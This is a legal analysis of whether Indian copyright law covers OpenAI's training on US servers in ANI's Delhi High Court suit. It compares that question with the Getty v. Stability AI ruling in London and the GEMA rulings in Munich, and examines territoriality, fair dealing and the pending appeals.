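# Where AI training happens: OpenAI's Indian jurisdiction challenge and the UK and German rulings

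## The legal questions raised by training in one country and use in another

Copyright gives the author of a work, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, control over certain uses of it. The most basic right, which lawyers call the reproduction right, is control over copying, including electronic storage. Each country has its own copyright statute, which normally covers only what people do inside that country. Generative AI fits this arrangement badly because a company such as OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, can collect text from websites all over the world, use it to train a model on servers in one country, and sell access to the model almost everywhere.

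Copyright owners in several countries have sued AI companies over the use of their works in training, and the companies have often answered that the copying happened elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI made this argument to the Delhi High Court, in a suit the Indian news agency ANI had filed two years earlier. OpenAI wants the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). Courts in London and Munich have faced similar questions.

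### From web page to answer

A news agency in Delhi publishes an article on its website. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, requests the page from the computer that hosts it, and that computer sends the page back. If that computer is in India and the crawler runs in the United States, the article crosses a border, and lawyers disagree about which country any copying at this point counts as happening in.

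The crawler's operator then stores the page. This is the clearest act of copying in the sequence, and it happens where the storage server is. The operator need not be the AI developer. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) recounts that OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages containing nearly a trillion words, and partly on WebText2, a collection that OpenAI had scraped itself. So there may be one copy of the Delhi article in an archive that an organisation made in one country, and a separate copy in a dataset that a developer downloaded from that archive in another country.

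In the next stage, processing, software discards low-quality or harmful material, puts the rest into a uniform format and usually extracts only the useful text, so the original page rarely survives intact. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts them into numbers (GPT-3 was trained on more than 300 billion tokens). Any of these steps can leave a new version of all or most of the article on the server that performs it.

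Then the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating the process many times. The chips have to read the tokenised article to do this, so working copies exist in the data centre during training. It is less clear what remains in the weights afterwards. Rättzén describes them as holding patterns and statistical relationships drawn from the data, but also cites evidence that some models have memorised protected works. Whether such a model contains a copy of those works is a separate dispute.

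The company installs the finished model on the servers that will run it, which may be in yet another country. This copies the model's weights, but it copies the Delhi article only if the weights contain it. Finally, a user asks a question, the model generates an answer on the server, and the company sends that answer to the user. If the answer closely repeats the article, it is a new copy, and perhaps also a communication of the article to the public, from the server to the user. Rättzén expected such answers to be the exception.

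Lawsuits challenge different parts of this sequence. A training claim alleges that copying works to train a model infringed copyright, while an output claim alleges that the model's answers reproduce protected works. The output claim usually has a clear connection to the user's country, because someone there received the text. The training claim may have none, which is why both sides care so much about where the servers were.

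### Books printed abroad

The problem predates computers. Suppose that copyright in a novel has expired in country X but not in country Y, and a printer in X ships copies to Y. The printing does not infringe copyright, because X no longer protects the novel and Y's statute does not cover printing in X. But the books are imported and sold in Y, where a statute can restrict those acts separately from the making of copies. UK law calls this kind of liability secondary infringement. The main copyright treaty, the *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, also has a provision on seizing infringing copies at import.

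If the owner of the novel sues the printer, the case raises four separate questions that reports on AI litigation tend to conflate.

1. **May this court hear the case?** This is jurisdiction, the court's power over a given defendant. WIPO's *When Private International Law Meets Intellectual Property Law*, a guide for judges from the UN agency for intellectual property, describes the common approach. A court has power over a defendant who lives in its country, even for things that happened elsewhere. Over a foreign defendant it needs some connection, such as a wrongful act or damage inside the country. If the printer shipped the books to Y itself, a court in Y probably has one.
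2. **Which country's law applies?** The answer need not be the court's own law. The owner might sue in X, where the printer lives and keeps its money, over the sales in Y. A court in X could hear that claim and would judge the sales by the law of Y.
3. **Did an act that this law restricts take place in its territory?** Under the law of Y, the printing did not. The importing did.
4. **Does a defence apply?** Y might allow a traveller to bring in one copy for private reading. That would not help with 5,000 copies for sale.

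A defendant can win on any one of these questions, but the consequences differ. If the court lacks jurisdiction, the copyright owner can still try another court. If no restricted act took place in the territory, the owner loses on the merits under that country's law, though perhaps not under another's. If a defence succeeds, the copying happened in the territory but was lawful.

Jurisdiction and applicable law are easy to confuse because both can depend on the same facts. The WIPO guide treats them as distinct, but acknowledges that a court may have to make what amounts to a preliminary finding of copyright infringement in its territory to decide whether it has jurisdiction. News coverage distinguishes them less carefully. The Reuters report presents the Delhi dispute as being about whether publishers can sue where people use chatbots or only where companies build them, which sounds like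 a question of jurisdiction. Yet the ruling OpenAI wants concerns the reach of Indian copyright law, which is a question of applicable law and of where the act took place. According to RawLaw's *ANI Media sought to stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT*, the Delhi judge's list of issues covered jurisdiction, infringement through training, infringement through outputs, and fair dealing (the Indian defence for uses that the statute permits), but did not include applicable law as a separate issue.

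### Territoriality and the law of the country of protection

Territoriality is the principle that a country's copyright law covers only acts done in that country. An author therefore holds separate national copyrights, each with its own scope and exceptions. *Private International Law Aspects of the Protection of Works* (Ginsburg, 1998), a study for WIPO, illustrates this with *Le Grand Secret*, a memoir by former French president François Mitterrand's doctor. A café owner in France scanned the book and put it online, and it soon appeared on websites in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The owner of the French copyright also owned British, American, Japanese and other national copyrights in the book.

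The principle still allows a court to take foreign events into account, Rättzén points out, so long as enough happened at home to count as an infringement there. Deciding whether enough did is called localisation. No treaty harmonises it and national statutes often don't address it, so judges have had to work out how to do it. In the *Lagardère* case of 2005, a French broadcaster used a transmitter in Germany to improve its reception in France. The European Court of Justice held that neither EU law nor international law stopped Germany from treating this as broadcasting on its own territory, even though the broadcaster had no commercial audience there.

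The answer also depends on the kind of act. According to Rättzén, courts have had little difficulty locating copying because it mostly happens in one place. A download to a server in country A, for example, is a copy made in country A. The location is less clear when the person giving the instruction is in one country and the server is in another. Acts that involve a recipient are inherently harder to locate. For online activity, the WIPO guide lists the locations of the person acting, the server, the recipient and the targeted audience, and courts in different countries have chosen differently among them.

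Territoriality determines how far each country's law extends, but a court must still decide which country's law to apply. Courts usually judge infringement by the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, a rule known as *lex loci protectionis*. Lawyers commonly trace the rule to Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, under which the extent of protection and the remedies are "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed".

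Scholars have argued over that awkward wording for decades. Ginsburg reported that most commentators take it to mean the country *for* which the owner wants protection against infringing acts taking place there. They reject the literal reading, under which the country "where" an owner claims protection could be the country of the court, since the owner claims it there. The two are often the same country, but they differ when the owner sues elsewhere, for instance where the defendant has assets.

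On a more sceptical reading, Article 5(2) only forbids discrimination and does not select a law. A court could then apply any law to a foreign author, provided it would apply the same law to a local one. Ginsburg thought the article both forbids discrimination and selects a law, because "governed exclusively" looks like a rule about which law applies. The 2019 WIPO guide still describes the point as under discussion.

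Ginsburg also considered treating the country where an infringement originates as the country of protection. The EU did something similar for satellite television in 1993, when it treated a broadcast as taking place in the country from which the signal is sent to the satellite. A court would then apply one law instead of dozens, but Ginsburg warned that the rule should also lead to a country well placed to give an effective remedy.

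Later drafters have tried to avoid the ambiguity. The EU's Rome II Regulation, which governs the choice of law for civil wrongs, refers to the country "for which" the owner claims protection. The non-binding Kyoto Guidelines use the same wording. *International Law Association's Guidelines on Intellectual Property and Private International Law*, by Ancel, Binctin and colleagues, sets out the guidelines with commentary and gives the example of a composer living in State X who sues there over an opera company's staging in State Y. The court in X would apply Y's copyright law to decide whether the staging infringed.

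Under the Guidelines, the law that governs a right also governs exceptions to it, such as fair use, the broad American defence. Wherever the case is heard, a company facing a claim under Indian law therefore has to rely on Indian fair dealing, while one facing a claim under US law can plead fair use.

Claimants have some room to choose which law applies, because they name the countries for which they want protection. But if an owner invokes the law of one country and the infringing act turns out to have taken place in another, the claim fails, as Rättzén notes. Owners who sue at home over foreign training therefore need either an act that their own law covers or a court willing to apply the foreign law.

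### The four cases

ANI's suit is the least advanced of the four. CMS, a law firm, dates the claim to 19 November 2024. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until trial. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the findings are prima facie, meaning provisional and not binding at trial, and the suit continues. ANI appealed, and the court issued notice on 15 September (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal Against Denial Of Interim*). On 21 November OpenAI filed its own challenge to part of the ruling.

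In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI pleaded that it had done all the training outside the UK. GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses and enforces rights for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers, brought both Munich cases. In its case against Suno, an American company that offers an AI music generator, GEMA relied on US law for the training in the United States and on German law for the model and its output in Germany, as TLBlog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains.

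| Parties | Court and date of ruling | Place of training | Claims | Stage at 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI v. OpenAI | Delhi High Court, 24 July 2026 | Servers abroad, according to OpenAI | Storage, training and outputs | Interim injunction refused; appeals by both sides, with OpenAI's listed for 5 December |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 | Outside the UK, according to Stability AI | Training and outputs (both dropped during the trial); secondary infringement through the model | Judgment after trial; under appeal |
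| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, 11 November 2025 | Not the basis of the claim | Copies of song lyrics in the model and in its answers | First-instance judgment finding infringement |
| GEMA v. Suno | Munich Regional Court, 31 July 2026 | United States | Training, under US law; the model and its outputs, under German law | First-instance judgment finding infringement |

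## The Delhi High Court's view: foreign storage as the last step in a chain begun in India

Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court ruled in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (neutral citation 2026:DHC:5900) on 24 July 2026, after twenty-one hearings over thirteen months. Ten of the ruling's 135 pages deal with OpenAI's objection that its servers are in the United States, and about four of those contain the judge's own reasoning.

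Although the list of issues mentioned only jurisdiction, Justice Bansal divided OpenAI's objection in two. He asked whether the court could hear the suit and whether the Copyright Act applied to the training claim. He provisionally found for ANI on both points but refused the injunction on other grounds.

### Why the court can hear the suit

Under section 20 of India's Code of Civil Procedure, a claimant can sue where the defendant lives or does business, or where at least part of the cause of action (the facts behind the claim) arose. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue where they themselves live or do business. ANI has its registered office and principal place of business in Delhi, which OpenAI did not dispute.

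The Supreme Court restricted the owner's choice of where to sue in *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015). An owner whose head office is in the place where the cause of action arose may not sue instead in a distant place where it also does business. Justice Bhat quoted the judgment at length in *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors* (2016). ANI sued at its head office, so the restriction did not affect it.

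For jurisdiction under section 20, Justice Bansal relied on the facts that OpenAI offers its services to users and subscribers across India, including Delhi, and that ChatGPT produced the disputed answers in Delhi when ANI typed in its prompts. *ANI v. OpenAI*, a commentary on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, calls section 62(2) a fairly obvious basis for jurisdiction but criticises the judge for barely explaining section 20. It argues that if those two facts are enough, a claimant can create jurisdiction by choosing where to prompt a chatbot, which would encourage forum shopping.

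That worry hardly applies to ANI, which sued where it is actually based. But the facts about Indian users may still have been necessary. In the *Blueberry* litigation, a single judge read section 62(2) as giving a court no jurisdiction over a foreign defendant when no part of the cause of action arose in the court's territory. An appeal bench reversed the outcome, but a court that shared the single judge's view would need part of the cause of action to have arisen in Delhi, and ChatGPT's answers meet that requirement.

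OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which send disputes to the courts of San Francisco. ANI replied that a suit for copyright infringement does not depend on a contract between OpenAI and its users. Justice Bansal does not discuss the clause in his reasons. OpenAI further argued that ANI had joined two separate causes of action, one about training and one about outputs, and had to establish jurisdiction for each. On this view, answers delivered in Delhi could not give the court power over copying in America. Justice Bansal answered this argument only when he considered the reach of the Act.

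### How the judge connected American storage to India

The court had appointed two amici curiae, independent advisers on the law. Both thought the court could hear the suit, but they disagreed about whether Indian law covered the training. Adarsh Ramanujan, an advocate, argued that training involves accessing data from India, transmitting it abroad and then storing it, and that the court should consider the process as a whole. Professor Arul George Scaria agreed with OpenAI that the Indian Act did not cover training that took place entirely abroad, even if it used data accessed from India. He pointed out that Getty Images had not pressed its training claim in London because the training had happened outside the UK.

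Justice Bansal adopted Ramanujan's theory. His argument runs as follows:

1. The Copyright Act has no force outside India. The judge said there could be "no doubt" about this, so he was not claiming a power to regulate foreign conduct as such.
2. Storing ANI's works on American servers is a "terminal step in the chain of events". The chain begins with access to the works from India and continues with their transmission abroad.
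3. The Act does not require a court to "sever the chain of events and examine only the last step".
4. If it did, infringers could evade Indian copyright law by moving the last link to servers abroad.
5. Scraping and training cannot be "entirely divorced" from the output claim, because the outputs are based on the training and appear in India. He was therefore "not inclined to separate the two causes of action".

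He provisionally concluded from this that one could not say "at this stage" that ruling on the alleged infringement through training would involve applying the Act outside India.

There are two arguments here, and either could fail without the other. One links the American storage to a crawler fetching the articles beforehand, and the other links it to people in India using the finished model afterwards.

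Justice Bansal's chain argument relies on access and transmission as the links in India, but he did not say that the Act restricts either of them. When he discussed infringement later in the judgment, he identified electronic storage as the relevant act. Parliament added such storage to the reproduction right in 1994, but by his own account it took place in the United States. If fetching a page from India already infringes the owner's rights there, ANI does not need the chain argument. Otherwise, the chain consists of unrestricted acts in India followed by a restricted act abroad, and it is hard to see which provision lets a court treat the whole chain as Indian.

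A defender could reply that the judge was deciding where to locate a single act that began in India and ended abroad. Copying a file from one country to another is arguably one event, and Rättzén's account of territoriality allows a court to consider foreign facts if enough happened in its own country. This seems the best reading of the passage, but Justice Bansal did not say so explicitly, and he set no test for how much has to happen in India.

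The factual premise also has little support. SpicyIP objects that OpenAI accessed the articles online and not "from India" as such, while the alleged copying and training occurred on American servers. The judge cited no evidence about where ANI's website was hosted. According to ANI's own submissions, its subscribers, which include leading news publications, carry its articles on their own sites, so a crawler could have collected an ANI story without visiting ANI's website.

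The concern about evasion is the most intuitive part of the reasoning. A developer can choose where to put its servers, and a news agency has no say. If the place of storage alone decided whether Indian copyright law applied, any company able to rent foreign computers could avoid that law while selling to Indian customers. But "evasion" doesn't describe OpenAI well, because it is an American company that says it trains in America, and nothing in the passage suggests that it moved its training to avoid Indian law. The concern is therefore a better reason for a rule aimed at future developers than for a finding about OpenAI.

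### Joining the training claim to the output claim

By refusing to separate the two claims, the court answered OpenAI's demand that ANI establish jurisdiction twice and gave the training a connection to India that did not depend on where any crawler found the articles. In LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Krishna Ravi Srinivas and Feba Sara Vinu of NALSAR University of Law call this one of the ruling's two weak points and accuse the court of conflating training and output.

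The judge's later findings strengthen the criticism. He held, again provisionally, that the answers ANI submitted as evidence probably came from ChatGPT's live web search, since ANI had published the articles after OpenAI trained the models. He also found that the answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. On his view, then, the Indian outputs meant to support the training claim did not infringe and did not come from training on those articles.

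The argument still has some force despite this. ChatGPT could not have written any answer, with or without a web search, unless OpenAI had first trained the model on something. The judge was also dealing with a preliminary objection, before any trial had tested the link ANI alleged between training and outputs. But the remaining connection is so general that it would tie every work in the training data to every country where the chatbot has users.

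### How far the finding goes

Law firms and academics interpret these few paragraphs differently. Srinivas and Vinu read them broadly, as allowing an Indian court to reach conduct mostly abroad as long as some step in the chain has a connection to India. Conventus Law likewise tells foreign AI companies that access and copy content published in India that they cannot escape Indian copyright jurisdiction just by locating their servers elsewhere. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) is more cautious. The firm agrees that copyright owners can bring both kinds of claim before Indian courts at this stage, but considers it still open for trial whether the Act governs all aspects of overseas training.

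The wording favours AZB & Partners' reading. Intepat also notes how careful the judge was. He declined to rule out that the Indian Act governs training in the United States, but he did not decide the question, so OpenAI can argue it again with evidence.

The judge also did not hold that any single link to India is enough. The case involved several: access from India, transmission out of India, a service aimed at Indian users, and answers delivered to them. If a developer scraped Indian newspapers but sold its model only in Brazil, the argument about access would still apply, but the argument about outputs would not. The ruling does not settle whether access alone would be enough.

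The finding is also vague about which parts of training it covers. The sentence about the terminal step concerns storage. The judge mentioned scraping and training more generally only when he joined the two claims, and he did not consider separately whether Indian law could apply to splitting text into tokens or adjusting a model's weights on a chip in the United States. Ramanujan, whose theory he adopted, had said that the court could decide only at trial whether those later processes infringe.

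### What the precedents decided

Justice Bansal relied on two earlier Delhi High Court decisions, but the court had not ruled in either case that the Copyright Act covers copying on a foreign server.

Blueberry Books, a Delhi publisher, published a children's book series called *Moral Stories*. In 2012 it discovered that an app named "Story Time for Kids" contained four of its stories, which it said were copied word for word. It sued a long list of companies, including several whose app stores carried the app. Amazon replied that its store served only customers in the United States, that there had been just 33 downloads, worth about $25, and that the Indian Act applied only to infringements in India. A single judge accepted this and removed Amazon from the suit, along with the Indian subsidiaries of Google and of Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. Two judges cancelled the removals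 on appeal, according to S.S. Rana & Co.'s *Division Bench Of Delhi High Court Denies Removal Of Google, RMPIL, Amazon* (2016).

As Justice Bansal said, Amazon's territorial argument failed, but the passage he quoted shows that it failed for lack of proof. The appeal judges called Amazon's claims about downloads contentious and declined to let it out of the case on the strength of them, because that would give "disproportionate weight to the pleadings of one party". They did not hold that the Act would apply if the downloads really had all been American. In ANI's suit, OpenAI described the foreign location of its training as undisputed, and Justice Bansal reasoned on the basis that the storage was in the United States. *Blueberry* therefore gives good support to his narrow finding that it was too early to reject the training claim on territorial grounds, but almost none to the chain theory.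 His judgment is also inconsistent about OpenAI's position on *Blueberry*, recording first that OpenAI called reliance on the case misplaced and later that OpenAI relied on it.

The second precedent concerned piracy on the messaging service Telegram. Neetu Singh, who writes textbooks and runs coaching centres for competitive examinations, found channels distributing her books and lectures without permission, sometimes for a fee. Telegram blocked the channels, but new ones appeared with almost identical names. Singh asked the court to make Telegram reveal who was running them. Telegram objected that it kept the data on servers in Singapore and that Singaporean law prohibited the disclosure.

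In the Delhi High Court's *Neetu Singh & Anr. versus Telegram FZ LLC & Ors* (2022), Justice Prathiba M. Singh defined the issue as whether she could order Telegram to identify the channels' creators. For the purposes of the application, Telegram did not contest the copyright in the material, and nobody disputed that the channels had distributed infringing copies. She ruled against Telegram and, according to MediaNama (2022), gave it two weeks to hand over the operators' phone numbers, IP addresses and email addresses in a sealed cover.

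SpicyIP objects that *Neetu Singh* was a dispute about enforcing a procedural order against an intermediary, and that the court did not decide whether it had power over infringement committed abroad. SpicyIP is right about what the case decided. The foreign servers mattered there because they held evidence about the infringers, whereas in ANI's suit the storage on foreign servers is itself the alleged infringement.

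ANI can still point to the language of the 2022 judgment, which goes much further than the result required. Justice Singh wrote that in an age of cloud computing "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied", and that a company could not prevent Indian courts from dealing with copyright disputes by keeping its servers elsewhere. Justice Bansal quoted these remarks and found them fully applicable. But Justice Singh could have ordered the disclosure without relaxing territoriality, since it was undisputed that people were distributing infringing copies in India.

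He noticed that difference. He observed that in *Neetu Singh* the data was on foreign servers but people were circulating it within the court's territory, and he immediately added that ChatGPT's outputs also appear there. The parallel works for the output claim but is much weaker for training, because Telegram's users were sharing Singh's actual books and lectures, whereas OpenAI does not circulate its stored training data to anyone in India.

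### OpenAI's win on fair dealing

Justice Bansal provisionally allowed the training claim to proceed under Indian law, then applied that law and found for OpenAI. But he held that storing a literary work electronically is reproduction, even if the storage is temporary and whatever its purpose. OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily, which counted as reproduction even if it deleted them after training. As Intepat stresses, the analysis rested on this admission because ANI had not shown that the particular articles in its complaint were used in training.

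However, storage does not infringe if section 52 of the Act permits it. Section 52(1)(a) permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research", among other purposes. Justice Bansal asked first whether OpenAI's purpose fitted those words and then whether the dealing was fair.

ANI argued that a commercial company could not rely on the provision. The judge disagreed, because other parts of section 52 expressly exclude commercial use and this one does not. According to AZB & Partners, he took "private" to cover companies as well as individuals, and considered the use private because only OpenAI's own models had access to the training data. The firm adds that he extended "research" to machine learning because an old statutory word can cover new technology. Srinivas and Vinu think he was stretching the word to fill a gap, since India has no specific exception for text and data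 mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works.

The fairness test also favoured OpenAI. The judge saw no use of ANI's works beyond training and no evidence that ANI had lost market share or subscription revenue, and he thought ChatGPT had considerable public benefits. ANI's articles were freely available on its website, and ANI had not accused OpenAI of using pirated copies or getting round a paywall, which also helped OpenAI.

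He would have refused the injunction on practical grounds too. In October 2024 ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested to him that money could compensate ANI for any loss. An injunction would affect millions of Indian users and, he believed, hold back the development of Indian models.

ANI wanted OpenAI to delete ANI's works in whatever form it held them, and OpenAI answered that American law required it to preserve the training data. The refusal also meant that Justice Bansal did not have to decide whether an Indian court should order a company to erase files in the United States.

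For now, a fair dealing defence protects OpenAI against the training claim in India, but ANI is challenging that defence on appeal. If the defence failed and the finding on territorial reach survived, OpenAI could be liable under Indian law for copies it made in America. OpenAI has brought its own challenge to the territorial finding.

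## OpenAI's view: Indian copyright law does not cover copying on foreign servers

OpenAI filed its challenge at the Delhi High Court on 21 November 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), the company wants the court to overturn the finding that Indian copyright law applies to the training claim. It argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright, and that the Indian Act does not extend to training on servers abroad. OpenAI had already made the territorial argument before Justice Bansal. Bar and Bench's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply* reports that OpenAI told the court at a hearing that it could not have infringed copyright in India because it stores its data and trains its models elsewhere.

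Reuters, which owns 26% of ANI but says it is not involved in running the agency, quotes one sentence of the filing: "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India." ANI disputes this and told Reuters that Indian law applies because training begins with taking articles from its website in India.

Justice Bansal held only that he could not say "at this stage" that the training claim would stretch the Act beyond India. An appeal court that disagreed with his reasoning could set it aside and leave the question for trial. OpenAI wants the court to go further and rule that the Act does not apply.

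### The course of the two challenges

Justice Bansal first heard ANI's suit on 19 November 2024, and framed the issues and appointed the two amici that day. He finished hearing argument on 27 March 2026 and ruled in July. ANI then appealed to a division bench, a two-judge panel that hears appeals from a single judge of the same court. Jha reported the appeal on 7 September in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*.

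On 15 September, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora issued notice calling on OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December, according to Srivastava's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*. They declined to restrain OpenAI before hearing its side, Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content* (2026) reports. The court also listed OpenAI's own challenge for 5 December.

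Reuters calls that challenge a "filing" and an "appeal", but it may technically be a cross-objection. A party that won usually cannot appeal just because it dislikes some of the court's reasons. But Order XLI, Rule 22 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a party in OpenAI's position, which won overall and is responding to the other side's appeal, to object to a finding against it. The difference would matter mainly if ANI dropped its appeal, because a court can still decide a cross-objection after the other side withdraws.

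### Why OpenAI is contesting a ruling it won

Only one of OpenAI's several possible defences to the training claim worked. OpenAI argued that storing articles was just an intermediate step towards extracting grammar, syntax and linguistic patterns, and so should not count as reproduction. Justice Bansal rejected this argument. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) explains that because OpenAI admitted at least temporary storage, its liability depended on fair dealing.

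In its appeal, ANI challenges that remaining defence. It argues that section 52 is a closed list of permitted purposes, and that the judge went beyond what Parliament wrote by treating large-scale commercial exploitation as "private or personal use, including research". ANI also asks why OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times to license news content if training is fair dealing. OpenAI pleaded that ANI's articles are a minuscule fraction of the training data, and ANI asks why, in that case, an injunction covering them would harm the development of AI.

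These are reasonable questions, but OpenAI has answers to both. Srivastava reports that the licences cover distribution as well as training, so a publisher may be selling something that fair dealing would not give OpenAI. On the injunction, the Broadband India Forum, an industry think tank that intervened on OpenAI's side, had warned of "cascading effects" if developers needed a licence from every newspaper and magazine. The concern was the claims that would follow ANI's. It is still uncertain whether the division bench will read "private" and "research" as generously as Justice Bansal did.

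If it does not, the territorial argument becomes OpenAI's main protection against a provisional finding that its training infringed copyright. That argument does not depend on what "private use" means or whether OpenAI treated ANI fairly.

A ruling that the Act does not cover American servers would also protect OpenAI against more claimants than Justice Bansal's fairness analysis, which relied partly on facts about ANI. ANI's articles were free to read, and it had not accused OpenAI of piracy. A book publisher with evidence of pirated copies might do better on fairness, but the ruling would still defeat its training claim if all the copying took place on those servers. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Indian Music Industry and the Digital News Publishers Association, which represent possible claimants, all intervened in support of ANI. Jha lists The Times Group, India Today Group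 and The Hindu among the Digital News Publishers Association's members.

### Fetching an article is not on the statutory list

OpenAI's argument starts with how the Copyright Act defines infringement. Under section 51, a person infringes copyright by doing, without a licence, something the Act reserves to the owner. Section 14 lists these reserved acts, which for a literary work include reproduction, electronic storage, communication to the public, translation and adaptation. Reading a work or gaining access to it is not on the list.

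OpenAI relied on this before the July ruling. Mondaq's *India's first GenAI litigation and the case for a statutory licensing model* reports OpenAI's submission that accessing content from a legitimate source, such as a freely accessible website, does not infringe copyright under section 14 and so needs no exception under section 52. This argument failed as a defence of the whole training process because OpenAI also stored what it accessed. It works better as an answer to Justice Bansal's theory that access and transmission connect the American storage to India.

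ANI replied that putting articles on a public website does not give everyone a licence to use them. The Indian Music Industry added that the reproduction right includes storage, so scraping and collecting works for training must infringe. Both are good points about copying, but neither makes access itself a restricted act, and Justice Bansal did not hold that it was. The computer that transmits the article out of India belongs to the website's host, which OpenAI does not control.

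This premise therefore looks sound unless fetching a page creates a copy in India for which OpenAI is responsible, in which case the chain begins with a restricted act. Whether fetching creates such a copy depends on technical facts that the July judgment did not examine.

OpenAI's readings of section 14 are in some tension. On storage, according to the Delhi High Court judgment, it argued that the section should be read in light of its purpose, not literally. On access, it relies on exactly what the section does and does not list. ANI could fairly say that a court willing to consider the Act's purpose on storage should also do so on access. But a judge can more easily use purpose to interpret the word "storing" than to add a new exclusive right to the list.

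### The storage took place in the United States

OpenAI next argues that storage, which the Act does restrict, happened outside India. Section 1(2) limits the Act to India, and Justice Bansal agreed that it has no force elsewhere. No one disputed that the training servers were in the United States.

ANI's main answer in 2025 and 2026 was that section 62(2) entitled it to sue in Delhi, where it has its head office, so the location of the servers was "of no consequence". This does not address OpenAI's objection, because section 62 determines which court may hear an infringement claim, and ANI still has to show an infringement. OpenAI added to the confusion by presenting its objection partly as one about jurisdiction under section 62.

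Some of ANI's supporters relied instead on *Banyan Tree Holding v. A. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009), a Delhi decision about when a court can hear a case against the operator of a website based elsewhere. The test is whether the operator purposefully targeted customers in the court's area, and OpenAI has paying subscribers in Delhi. OpenAI replied that the test cannot give a court power over causes of action that arose outside India. Justice Bansal did not rely on *Banyan Tree* in his reasons. Even if he had, selling subscriptions in Delhi would show that OpenAI does business there, not that it copied anything there.

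ANI's stronger reply, which it gave Reuters, is that training begins when OpenAI takes the articles. ANI admits where the servers are, but not that everything it calls training happened on them. OpenAI's two arguments are therefore less independent than they look, because OpenAI can concede that the process began in India only if the Indian part has no legal significance, and for that it must rely on its argument about access.

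Section 2(m) defines an "infringing copy" as a reproduction "made or imported in contravention of the provisions of this Act", which gives OpenAI some further support. By providing separately for imports, Parliament seems to have expected Indian law to deal with foreign copies when they enter the country rather than when they are made. The wording is not conclusive, since the importer and the maker are often different people, but it fits OpenAI's reading better than the judge's.

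Justice Bansal's remaining answer was that infringers could otherwise escape Indian law by moving the storage abroad. OpenAI can reply that American copyright law still applies to the storage. ANI, as a foreign owner, can claim protection there through the Berne Convention. It therefore has a remedy in America, though a much less attractive one than a suit in India, because suing there would be expensive and ANI would have to overcome a fair use defence. OpenAI can also argue that if Indian publishers need a better remedy, Parliament has to create it, because the risk of evasion does not show that any restricted act took place in India.

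### Training and outputs as separate acts

Justice Bansal also connected the training to India through the answers ChatGPT gives there. OpenAI has to rebut this connection too to defeat the training claim, so it insisted on treating training and outputs as two causes of action.

Andres Guadamuz, an expert on AI and copyright, supports OpenAI on this point in TechnoLlama's *Llama in India*. He was impressed by most of the judgment and finds only this part dubious. He sees good reasons to treat training and outputs as separate acts, and says that joining them in a single chain does "exactly what the extraterritoriality limit is meant to prevent".

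Guadamuz's summary slightly simplifies the ruling. The judge's chain ended at storage, and he used a separate argument to bring in the outputs. The objection applies to the argument about outputs, but it does not by itself rebut the argument that scraping connects the storage to India, so OpenAI also needs its point about access.

The case for treating training and answers separately is strong. A developer copies articles to train a model before any user has typed a prompt. The user may be in another country, and the answer may have nothing to do with those articles. The legal tests also differ. Storing a complete article is reproduction even if no human sees it, but an answer infringes only if it takes a substantial part of the article. A company could therefore infringe by training and never produce an infringing answer. Justice Bansal also considered the two separately in his judgment,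 first the answers and then the storage, and applied different tests to them.

According to Guadamuz, OpenAI showed that it had trained the two models behind ANI's output examples in April 2022 and April 2024, while most of the articles in those examples appeared in August and September 2024. He notes that other dates are circulating, but finds that the training came before the article in every example. OpenAI therefore cannot have stored those articles to train those models. On this evidence, ANI's claim about storage for training and its claim about output concern different works.

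The court replied that the output claim is "based on training of the LLM". ANI put it more concretely, saying that once OpenAI has fed an article into a model, nobody can remove it and the answers continue to reflect it. If ANI proved this at trial, the link between American training and Indian outputs would be much closer. Justice Bansal found no support for it in the examples he had, and left memorisation, a model's retention of training works in a form it can reproduce, to be tested with evidence.

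But even proof of memorisation might not show that the original storage in America infringed Indian copyright. If ChatGPT recited an ANI article to a user in Delhi, ANI would have a good claim in India over that output, but not necessarily over the storage. Similarly, in the earlier example of the novel, the printer in country X does not infringe country Y's copyright by printing books that are later sold in Y.

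### What a win would change

Because each side is challenging a different finding, the training claim could end up in any of four positions.

| Division bench's provisional view | Indian Act may cover the American storage | Indian Act does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Training is fair dealing | OpenAI keeps its present defence | OpenAI has two defences |
| Training is not fair dealing | OpenAI faces a likely finding of infringement | The training claim still fails |

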